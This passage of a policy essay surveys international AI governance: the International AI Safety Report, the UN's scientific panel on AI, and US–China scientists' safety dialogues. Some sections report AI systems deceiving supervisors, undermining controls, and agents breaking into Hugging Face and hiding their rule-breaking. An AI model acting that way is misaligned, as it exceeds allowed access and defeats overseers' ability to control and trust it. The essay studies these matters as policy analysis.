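The report lost little expertise as a result, since scientists at American universities helped write it and the leading American companies reviewed it. The political loss is greater because most leading developers are American, and their government can now more easily disown the findings.

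The other 29 countries also commit to very little by supporting the report. A government does not endorse the findings by nominating a panel member, and according to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

### What the report has influenced

Officials have praised the report, and ministers from Britain, France, South Korea and India have written forewords to it. *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the report to the Australian public and names the country's panel member. Policy researchers also cite the report, for example in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

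A citation does not show that the report changed anyone's decisions. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments, but leading companies had adopted such commitments before the first full edition appeared.

The report's clearest link to a law is in California. The governor's working group relied on the report for background on AI's capabilities and risks, and legislators then copied several of the group's principles into the findings of SB 53. But the working group developed those principles itself, and the international report supplied only some of the evidence behind them.

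The report's contributors have probably had more influence than its text. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, has helped write every edition of the international one. Bengio and Marietje Schaake, one of his senior advisers, each chaired a group that drafted the EU's code of practice. Bengio also helped plan the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which sets priorities for AI safety research, and Sören Mindermann, then the international report's scientific lead, helped coordinate the writing of the *Consensus*. These people would have taken their ideas to California, Brussels and Singapore even without the report, so its effect is hard to isolate.

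The UN's scientific panel on AI described the same evidence dilemma in July 2026, warning that by the time evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so its warning may not be independent of the International AI Safety Report.

The team timed the report's first full edition for the Paris summit of February 2025, which was a good opportunity to influence governments. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a leaked draft of the summit statement that barely mentioned the aims of Bletchley. It also cites a report in the *Times* that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk and AI's environmental impact. The edition that Bengio presented in Paris had sections on loss of control and on the environment, but this evidence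 did not determine what governments were willing to discuss.

### The proposal to form consensus at NeurIPS

Bommasani thinks the report should continue to synthesise evidence and that another body should establish what AI scientists agree on. He does not want to add to the work on the report, which already takes more than 100 people many months to produce. The report could publish the results of a separate process.

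The rules already direct Bengio to seek consensus, but only among panel members on the report's wording. The panel's thirty government nominees can accept a sentence even if researchers in the field disagree about the underlying science.

Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, take on the task. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and he argues that no other venue has the same power to bring AI researchers together or the same standing to speak for them. He suggests three inexpensive trials:

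- A standing working group would discuss disputed questions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- For one year, a special track would invite papers that help build consensus, such as surveys of scientists' views or analyses of why studies conflict.
- The main programme would include debates, and the organisers would survey researchers before and after the conference.

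Safety testing is one area where this might help. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, but researchers have not agreed on which methods qualify. Researchers could try to establish which tests measure what they are supposed to and how much each costs to run. Legislators would still decide how much expense to impose on companies.

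Some researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, that its scope has always grown, and that he has chosen questions that depend on technical expertise. Others would say AI researchers are too divided to agree on anything important. He points out that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about AI's dangers can still agree on better ways to measure them.

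Industry influence is a harder problem, because NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding and some of its leaders come from industry. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this influence much as it does conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, while a joint position on safety tests would affect nearly every AI company that sponsors the conference. The proposal would be stronger if the working group had its own funding and excluded people with a financial stake in the outcome.

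### Which risks the report covers

The report's scope has narrowed since Seoighe asked for a broader one. In 2024 Bengio promised more detail on the environment and on unequal access to AI around the world, and the first full report had a section on each. The 2026 edition focuses on emerging risks and drops both sections, along with those on bias and privacy. It still covers jobs and has a new section on human autonomy.

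Bengio's reasons for the change are that policymakers most need careful analysis where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, can deal with AI's broader effects. The panel's first report did cover human rights and the environment, so the division of labour has worked so far.

The narrower scope still has a drawback. The interim report called bias a "well-evidenced problem", while Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for some emerging risks comes from theory, modelling and laboratory studies. An official who reads only the 2026 edition could learn more about possible future harms than about existing discrimination. A short summary of the excluded risks, with references to the best reviews of each, would fix much of this without adding much length.

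### Whether governments can ignore a report without recommendations

If a report makes no recommendations, a minister can praise it and carry on as before without having to justify rejecting any advice. After the Paris summit, this criticism is hard to dismiss.

Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, has defended the report's neutrality on policy. China Daily quotes him as saying that, whatever people think about particular policies, policymakers' priority is to understand the situation better. Neutrality also lets China, the EU and Saudi Arabia nominate advisers to the same panel even though they would be unlikely to agree on what governments should do, but it did not keep the United States involved.

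The International AI Safety Report could do more within its rules. For example, it could compare the evidence on what licensing, audits and incident reporting each achieve and cost, without recommending one over another. Governments might still ignore the comparison, but they would know what the alternatives were.

### Dependence on Britain and on one chair

Britain promised in January 2025 to run the report's secretariat until governments agreed on a long-term international host. AISI still hosted it a year later, and the British state owns the copyright in the 2026 edition. A British policy change or budget cut could therefore stop the series.

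Government nominees and companies commented on the draft of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and the writers used some of their comments. The report therefore goes too far when it says that neither governments nor industry had any influence over the content. A better defence of the report is that Bengio could reject any comment, and that Britain agreed from the start that the scientists would be completely independent.

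Readers may still suspect that the host influences which subjects the report covers. AISI stopped working on bias in February 2025, and the report dropped its section on bias a year later. There is no evidence that one led to the other, and Bengio says the new scope followed extensive consultation. An international secretariat would reduce this suspicion, but it would need money from several governments, each of which might want something in return. Mila has already taken on more of the work, with five named staff on the 2026 edition, up from two the year before.

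The report depends even more on Bengio, who has had the final say on every edition. He is also a prominent campaigner for AI regulation and publicly supported SB 1047, which gives a sceptical government an easy excuse to dismiss the findings. Fixed terms for the chair, or a co-chair less worried about extreme risks, would weaken that excuse.

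## The UN scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who review research on AI for the United Nations. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, over American opposition. It covers more subjects than the *International AI Safety Report* and has a mandate from the UN's member states. Unlike the UN's climate panel, it does not have its findings approved by governments. Critics have worried about its ties to AI companies and donors.

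### How the General Assembly created the panel

In 2024, a temporary group advising the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a scientific panel on AI. That September, states agreed to set one up as part of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. They also agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and civil society would discuss AI policy. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details.

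Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the panel to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year, and allows it to add shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. The reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country.

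The panel is not allowed to study military AI, including autonomous weapons and any military aspect of AI's use in biology and chemistry. This restriction was in the United Nations' July 2025 draft but not in the opening of the June draft.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States did not ask for a vote on it, although that same morning it demanded one on another resolution, which it alone opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

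### The appointment vote

An open call for members in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries (the United Nations' *FAQ*). Guterres recommended 40 people, weighing their expertise, region and gender as well as nominations from governments. No country or employer could have more than two members. The United States, China and Germany each got two.

The United States then asked for a recorded vote on the list. On 12 February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members recorded no vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel along with Russia and China, as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

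The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) summarises her speech and the replies.

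The panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection was partly misplaced. It applies more to the Global Dialogue, because the resolution calls on the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. That gives a country that wants no international rules some reason to object early.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia nominated, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

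### How the climate panel does it

The usual model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The UN's AI panel works differently at almost every step.

| Step | Climate panel | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the questions | Governments agree on an outline of each report | The panel chooses, within the resolution's limits |
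| Choosing the authors | Governments and organisations nominate; an elected scientific bureau selects | The Secretary-General recommends; the General Assembly appoints |
| Writing | Hundreds of scientists | The 40 members, with a small drafting staff |
| Reviewing drafts | Outside experts, then experts and governments | Wider consultation only after the first report |
| Approving the summary | Governments, line by line | The panel itself |
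| Setting the rules of procedure | A plenary of all member governments | The resolution does not say |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | One year |

Government delegates approve the summary line by line at a meeting with the report's authors. A delegation that dislikes a sentence can hold it up until everyone accepts a new wording. The authors can refuse any wording that contradicts the full report, but they cannot stop governments from leaving things out. For example, the draft of a summary on cutting emissions included charts that grouped emissions by countries' income. Governments removed the charts in April 2014, though they stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

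In return, a government that has approved every line finds it harder to dispute the science. The effect has limits, since in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

The UN panel sensibly works on a yearly cycle, because the climate panel's six-year cycle would be too slow for AI. A six-year assessment begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT would still be unfinished. But a yearly cycle leaves outsiders much less time to find mistakes.

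### How much say governments should have

A panel like this needs the trust of both scientists and governments. Scientists will trust it if its methods are rigorous and it can publish findings that governments dislike. Governments are more likely to use its work if they think it understands their priorities and represents countries like theirs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) argues that too much government involvement damages the science, while complete isolation can make the panel's work irrelevant to governments.

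Its author, Tony Oweke, negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He says the bloc wanted a modest way for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any such way to guide the panel.

Both positions are understandable. Most developing countries have few AI researchers and no leading AI company, so the General Assembly is one of the few places where they can have any influence over AI. Richer countries could point to the climate panel, where approving reports has become harder as climate change has become more political. They also had less to lose from a panel without government guidance, because their institutes and companies would still produce much of the research it reviewed.

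The richer countries got most of what they wanted, since no government approves or reviews the panel's reports. Developing countries gained a co-chair and a geographically balanced membership. States could not agree on detailed principles for how the panel should work, so they passed a vague resolution that left the procedures open.

Governments kept some indirect influence over the panel. The resolution allows the General Assembly to decide in 2027 whether the panel's terms should continue. It also requires the UN to support the panel from existing resources, so the panel depends on donations for any further funding. Because it needs both renewal and donors, the panel has some reason to avoid angering many governments at once.

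States also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for money and for control of AI policy. According to Oweke, states preferred a secretariat drawn from several agencies to one run by the UN's digital technology office. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies. The competition continued on the day the panel released its first report, when the UN's telecommunications agency helped announce a separate AI commission. The commission's co-chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce (The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*).

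### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026. It elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members then held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the panel on content.

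The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. Unlike the climate panel's reports, this one has no fixed scale for expressing uncertainty, so readers have to judge how strong a finding is from the verbs used to state it.

Some of the report's firmest language, with no "may" or "could", concerns safety testing. The report says that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data companies choose to share. It concludes that without the kind of independent assessment that drugs and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The experience of the British and American testing institutes supports these claims.

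On loss of control, the report states that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" and that some AI agents already violate their instructions. But it says only that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may" lead to catastrophe. Bengio went a little further at the launch, saying that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua. The lack of a guarantee gives governments little indication of how likely a catastrophe is, and the report gives no probability.

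The panel is most cautious about AI's effect on jobs, saying that current research "does not allow a clear conclusion". One study found that in occupations exposed to AI, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel infers that the same technology can have different effects in different countries, but it does not rule out that part of the gap comes from differences in the data the studies used.

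The panel's report gives more space than most reports on frontier AI to people in countries that don't build it. About 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025, and 15% was in China. AI models work well in only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or so languages, and mistakes in the others can be dangerous. In Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, one translation system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

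The panel suggests that countries invest in their own infrastructure and pool resources. The Tech Policy Press article *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that a domestic data centre may still run on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. A country that relies on these would have more AI but not much more control over it.

Five researchers linked to Umeå University in Sweden criticised the report's methods a week after it appeared. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had smoothed over disagreements it was supposed to record. The report's disclaimer says that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" ("unilateral" presumably means "unanimous") and that nobody has to endorse every point, but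 it does not say who disagreed about what. This is a real weakness in a report by 40 people from such different fields, and even a few footnotes would have reduced it.

The same critics said that the panel warned about companies assessing themselves, then relied on evidence from developers or groups close to them. This is partly fair, because the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months draws on work by METR, which needs companies' cooperation to test their models. The critics also complained that the report covers inequality and present harms in much less depth than catastrophic risk. This is less convincing, because six of the report's eight general findings concern concentrated power, unequal access, the conditions for useful AI, misinformation or human rights.

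### What the Geneva dialogue could do with it

The panel finished its report in time for the first Global Dialogue, scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. Under the resolution, the panel presents its report at the meeting, ministers and other participants discuss AI governance, and the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia in 2026, write a summary. States do not vote on the report or promise to act on it.

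Delegations cannot bargain over the report's wording, which protects the science but also makes the report easy to ignore, since a minister can attend the presentation without accepting or rejecting anything. The resolution leaves any attempt at agreement to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. According to Mila, the panel's next annual report will inform that meeting. The "common understandings" that the meeting's co-chairs seek will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments could use the panel's findings at the meeting, but they are not obliged to.

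### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 September the panel published an unedited advance version of its first thematic brief so that world leaders meeting in New York could read it. The brief covered the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer. An annual report would have come too late, and the climate panel has no equally quick way to respond to an event.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. According to the panel, the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel worries more that the way developers now train agents can give those agents goals the developers did not choose. An agent may then break safety rules it recognises and hide what it has done. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it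 does not treat uncertainty as evidence that humans will stay in control.

The summary is worded more strongly than that careful position. It says the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", which is a broad conclusion to draw mainly from one incident, even with other research supporting it.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats a company's failure as a technical mystery. They say that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give an agent a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce few rules. They also object to phrases that attribute motives to software, such as the brief's statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward.

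Much of this dispute is about who is responsible, since the critics describe a mechanism similar to what AI researchers call misalignment. Researchers use that term when a system's training leads it to take harmful shortcuts that its developers did not want. The brief itself attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment.

The critics have a stronger point about remedies. They want governments to rely on corporate liability, which does not require agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. The brief discusses liability but says it raises difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to pay. Those questions are real, but courts face similar ones after industrial accidents. A court would also need technical evidence about which precautions were reasonable, so governments would gain from pursuing both approaches.

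### Members and donors with ties to the industry

Developing and developed countries disagreed about the role of governments, but they widely agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that it can be, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two of the four, Google DeepMind research director Joëlle Barral and Microsoft scientist Girmaw Abebe Tadesse.

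The panel's preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor whose wealth comes from the technology industry, but does not disclose how much money each gave. On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

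Candidates for the panel had to declare any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. In its published defence of the panel, the UN says these rules help keep its advice impartial, and that no part of the UN, including the secretariat, reviews or approves the panel's findings.

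Members must declare conflicts of interest to the UN, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations, name anyone to assess them or say when a member must step aside. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The climate panel keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish itemised declarations and to have a similar committee, with rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea of a panel.

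None of the reported ties proves that a company or donor changed a finding. The panel examined an accident at OpenAI and criticised companies' control over safety testing in its preliminary report. But a conflict of interest can also affect which subjects a panel leaves out or which remedies it prefers, and outsiders cannot check for that without the declarations and some record of the discussions.

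The simplest solution would be to exclude company employees, as the EU does by requiring members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI developers. The argument against this is that the UN panel would lose knowledge it needs. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and much of what they know about testing and training never appears in a journal. The EU's panel can make up for this by alerting officials who can demand information from companies, while the UN panel can only read what others publish and ask for help.

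The argument has limits, because a Google employee on the panel must still keep Google's information confidential. She can tell her colleagues which published results look implausible or how developers usually run a test, but she cannot share confidential results. The panel could get much of the same help by asking company scientists to comment on drafts, as the *International AI Safety Report* does. The resolution already allows the panel to consult outside experts.

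If company scientists stay on the panel, they could work on technical questions and withdraw from decisions about their employers, market concentration or liability. Tucker and colleagues think it is up to member states and the UN Secretariat to set up a committee to enforce this. The 40 members could publish their own declarations without waiting for the committee.

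## Scientists' talks between China and the West

Most leading developers of frontier AI are American or Chinese. In 2025 the two countries' governments hardly discussed its risks with each other, but their scientists kept meeting. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior researchers together five times to agree on what developers and governments should do. Some of their proposals later appeared in official texts, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it is hard to show that the scientists caused either.

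### What unofficial talks can do

Nobody at a Track 2 meeting represents a government, so a scientist can discuss weaknesses in her country's safety tests as a technical problem without making a diplomatic concession. Participants can also try out proposals that neither government has approved, and officials can later adopt or ignore them without embarrassment.

Unofficial talks can also continue when official relations break down. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds of talks on AI and national security since 2019, through a pandemic and a trade war, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). The most concrete result is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of the same terms.

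The precedent usually cited for these talks is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned that nuclear war could end humanity, and urged scientists to meet and assess the danger. Twenty-two people from ten countries did so in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They included three from the Soviet Union and one from China, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan.

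Historians credit Pugwash with supplying ideas and contacts for several arms control treaties, but rarely with causing one. In the early 1960s, talks on a nuclear test ban stalled over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", to reduce the need for inspectors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. The governments still could not agree on inspections, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

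In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista also credits these scientists with helping to persuade Soviet leaders that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences in 1972. Cost was also important, as were spy satellites, which made the limits easier to check. Evangelista argues that the Soviet Union was so centralised that outsiders found it hard to reach its leaders, but that an idea could become policy quickly once they accepted it.

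### The five International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, started the dialogues, and a nonprofit called the Safe AI Forum organises them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

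| Place | Date | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 31 October 2023 | The four founders; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton; the former diplomat Fu Ying; the head of Zhipu AI |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar; Sam Bowman of Anthropic |
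| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton; Bowman; a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun; two staff of a Chinese state research institute |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | The four founders |

The Oxford group met the day before the Bletchley summit. It asked governments to register models above a capability threshold, track incidents and require independent audits. Developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and would have to show regulators that their systems would not cross certain "red lines", which the group left to be defined later.

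The scientists who met in Beijing proposed five red lines. They wanted to prohibit AI systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators", and systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is addressed mainly to governments, which would enforce the lines through domestic rules and international agreements. The limits on weapons and cyberattacks are fairly easy to understand, but a ban on seeking power is vaguer, because an AI agent that rents more computing capacity to finish a task has already gained some power.

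On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The account does not name the officials, and their enthusiasm did not commit them to any action.

In Venice the group turned to enforcement. It proposed emergency agreements under which national safety authorities would meet, register models and report incidents to one another (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines, and countries could make market access conditional on compliance, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out. The group also wanted more money for verification research, so that countries could check one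 another's claims. Futurism complained that the statement offered plenty of remedies but described the risks only vaguely.

The Shanghai meeting dealt with a more specific danger, AI systems that deceive the people who supervise them. The signatories wrote that some systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release, and called for an international body to coordinate verification of the red lines. They also wanted research on systems that are safe by design.

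The London statement has the most detailed requests. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in full. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states had possessed. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger testing and a delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They asked developers to give trusted defenders early access to models that are good at hacking, and to check the identity of other users. They also asked governments to build their own capacity to test models and to make companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders.

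The London statement also shifted the focus from what AI might do by itself to what criminals and terrorists might do with it. It mentions loss of control only as a future danger. This was probably a good choice for a statement that singles out the United States and China, because both governments want to keep terrorists away from pathogens, whether or not they trust each other.

### Why research priorities were easier to agree on

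In April 2025 Singapore hosted a scientific meeting with the more modest aim of setting out which safety problems researchers should work on. The resulting paper, the *Singapore Consensus*, had 88 signatories from 11 countries. It grouped the problems into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment.

A second meeting in May 2026 produced a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, UK AISI and the EU AI Office, all writing in a personal capacity. The new edition adds a fourth group of problems, on preparing society for failures and misuse, because prevention alone had not stopped a growing number of incidents.

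Few of these people could have signed a treaty draft together. A research agenda is easier to agree on because it doesn't require companies to give up releases or governments to make concessions. Everyone gains if somebody finds a way to test a model that can detect when it is being tested. Casper and Mindermann write that agreeing on such priorities has "little to no competitive cost", except where sensitive intellectual property is involved. A list of priorities also leaves room for disagreement, since researchers who think a topic is missing can ask to add it without removing anyone else's.

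But the 2026 edition acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Developers had too little reason to use them, and more research will not change that. The *Consensus* calls itself "not a policy document", so it can point to the need for stronger incentives but cannot settle what they should be.

### How Chinese scientists advise the state

Until February 2025, China had no obvious counterpart to Britain's AISI. That month, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence formed the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. Carnegie described it as a "loose coalition", according to China Focus. Its members include two agencies with direct government ties. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), whose staff signed the Shanghai statement.

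In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a framework for managing frontier risks that resembles Western companies' safety frameworks. Its "red lines" mark risks that developers should not accept, and its "yellow lines" give early warning. The framework requires tests for extreme risks before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) from GCSP, a Geneva security policy centre. No law obliges Chinese companies to adopt it. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, attended the Shanghai dialogue that month, and Concordia's head, Brian Tse, signed its statement.

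Chinese scientists have several ways to reach officials. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed three of the IDAIS statements, has chaired an expert committee on AI governance for the science ministry. Researchers also help write technical standards through a national committee, TC260, whose 2025 safety framework covers loss of control. Scientists occasionally lecture to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. After one such lecture in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies.

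Chinese scientists can also reach officials through the party press. In January 2026 *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published a conversation with Zeng Yi, who had signed the first three IDAIS statements, about why superintelligence had attracted attention around the world. The newspaper has a much larger official audience than any conference.

Smaller meetings take place between the dialogues. On 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI and to discuss international coordination. The forum's head, Fynn Heide, also took a delegation to Tsinghua that month. The comparison was useful because two governments can hardly coordinate their reporting rules without knowing what each already requires.

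### Official contacts in 2026

The US and Chinese governments held one official meeting on AI risk under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

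On 20 September in New York, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents, but he kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Chinese commerce ministry described the talks as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

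Xi's state visit to Washington followed that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two sides had agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next round in November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese commentary account that had spoken to negotiators and Track 2 participants, suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a serious risk, then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do about a side that fails to report.

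Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke there against global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent added that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

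On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The scientists had made proposals on that subject in Oxford, Venice and Shanghai.

### Whether the talks changed official texts

| Proposal | Later official text | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Register powerful models (Oxford) | Filing duties in China and the EU | China's began before the talks, and the EU was already negotiating its own |
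| Spend a third of research budgets on safety (Oxford) | None | |
| Prove to regulators that a model is safe before release (Oxford, Venice) | None in full; the EU requires an assessment | |
| No self-copying without human approval (Beijing) | Ministers' statement at the Seoul summit, May 2024 | Evaluators had tested for it since early 2023 |
| No help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks (Beijing) | EU code of practice and SB 53, as risks to manage | Companies' own policies; older security concerns |
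| No deception of developers (Beijing, Shanghai) | SB 53, as a reportable incident in some cases | Laboratory experiments on deception |
| Report incidents between countries (Venice) | US–China channel, September 2026 | The break-ins of summer 2026 |
| An international body to coordinate verification of red lines (Shanghai) | None | |
| Keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists (London) | Protocol announced by Bessent, May 2026 | A shared interest that is older than the talks |

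The best textual evidence that the talks influenced governments comes from the Seoul summit. The Beijing statement said that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Ten weeks later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU listed a system that replicates itself "without explicit human approval or permission" among possible severe risks. Tse of Concordia AI had also urged the summit to agree on red lines, according to the organization's own record. The idea came from evaluators such as ARC Evals, but the scientists may have contributed the phrase. China, one of the two main countries, did not sign the ministers' statement, which was the first intergovernmental text to include the norm.

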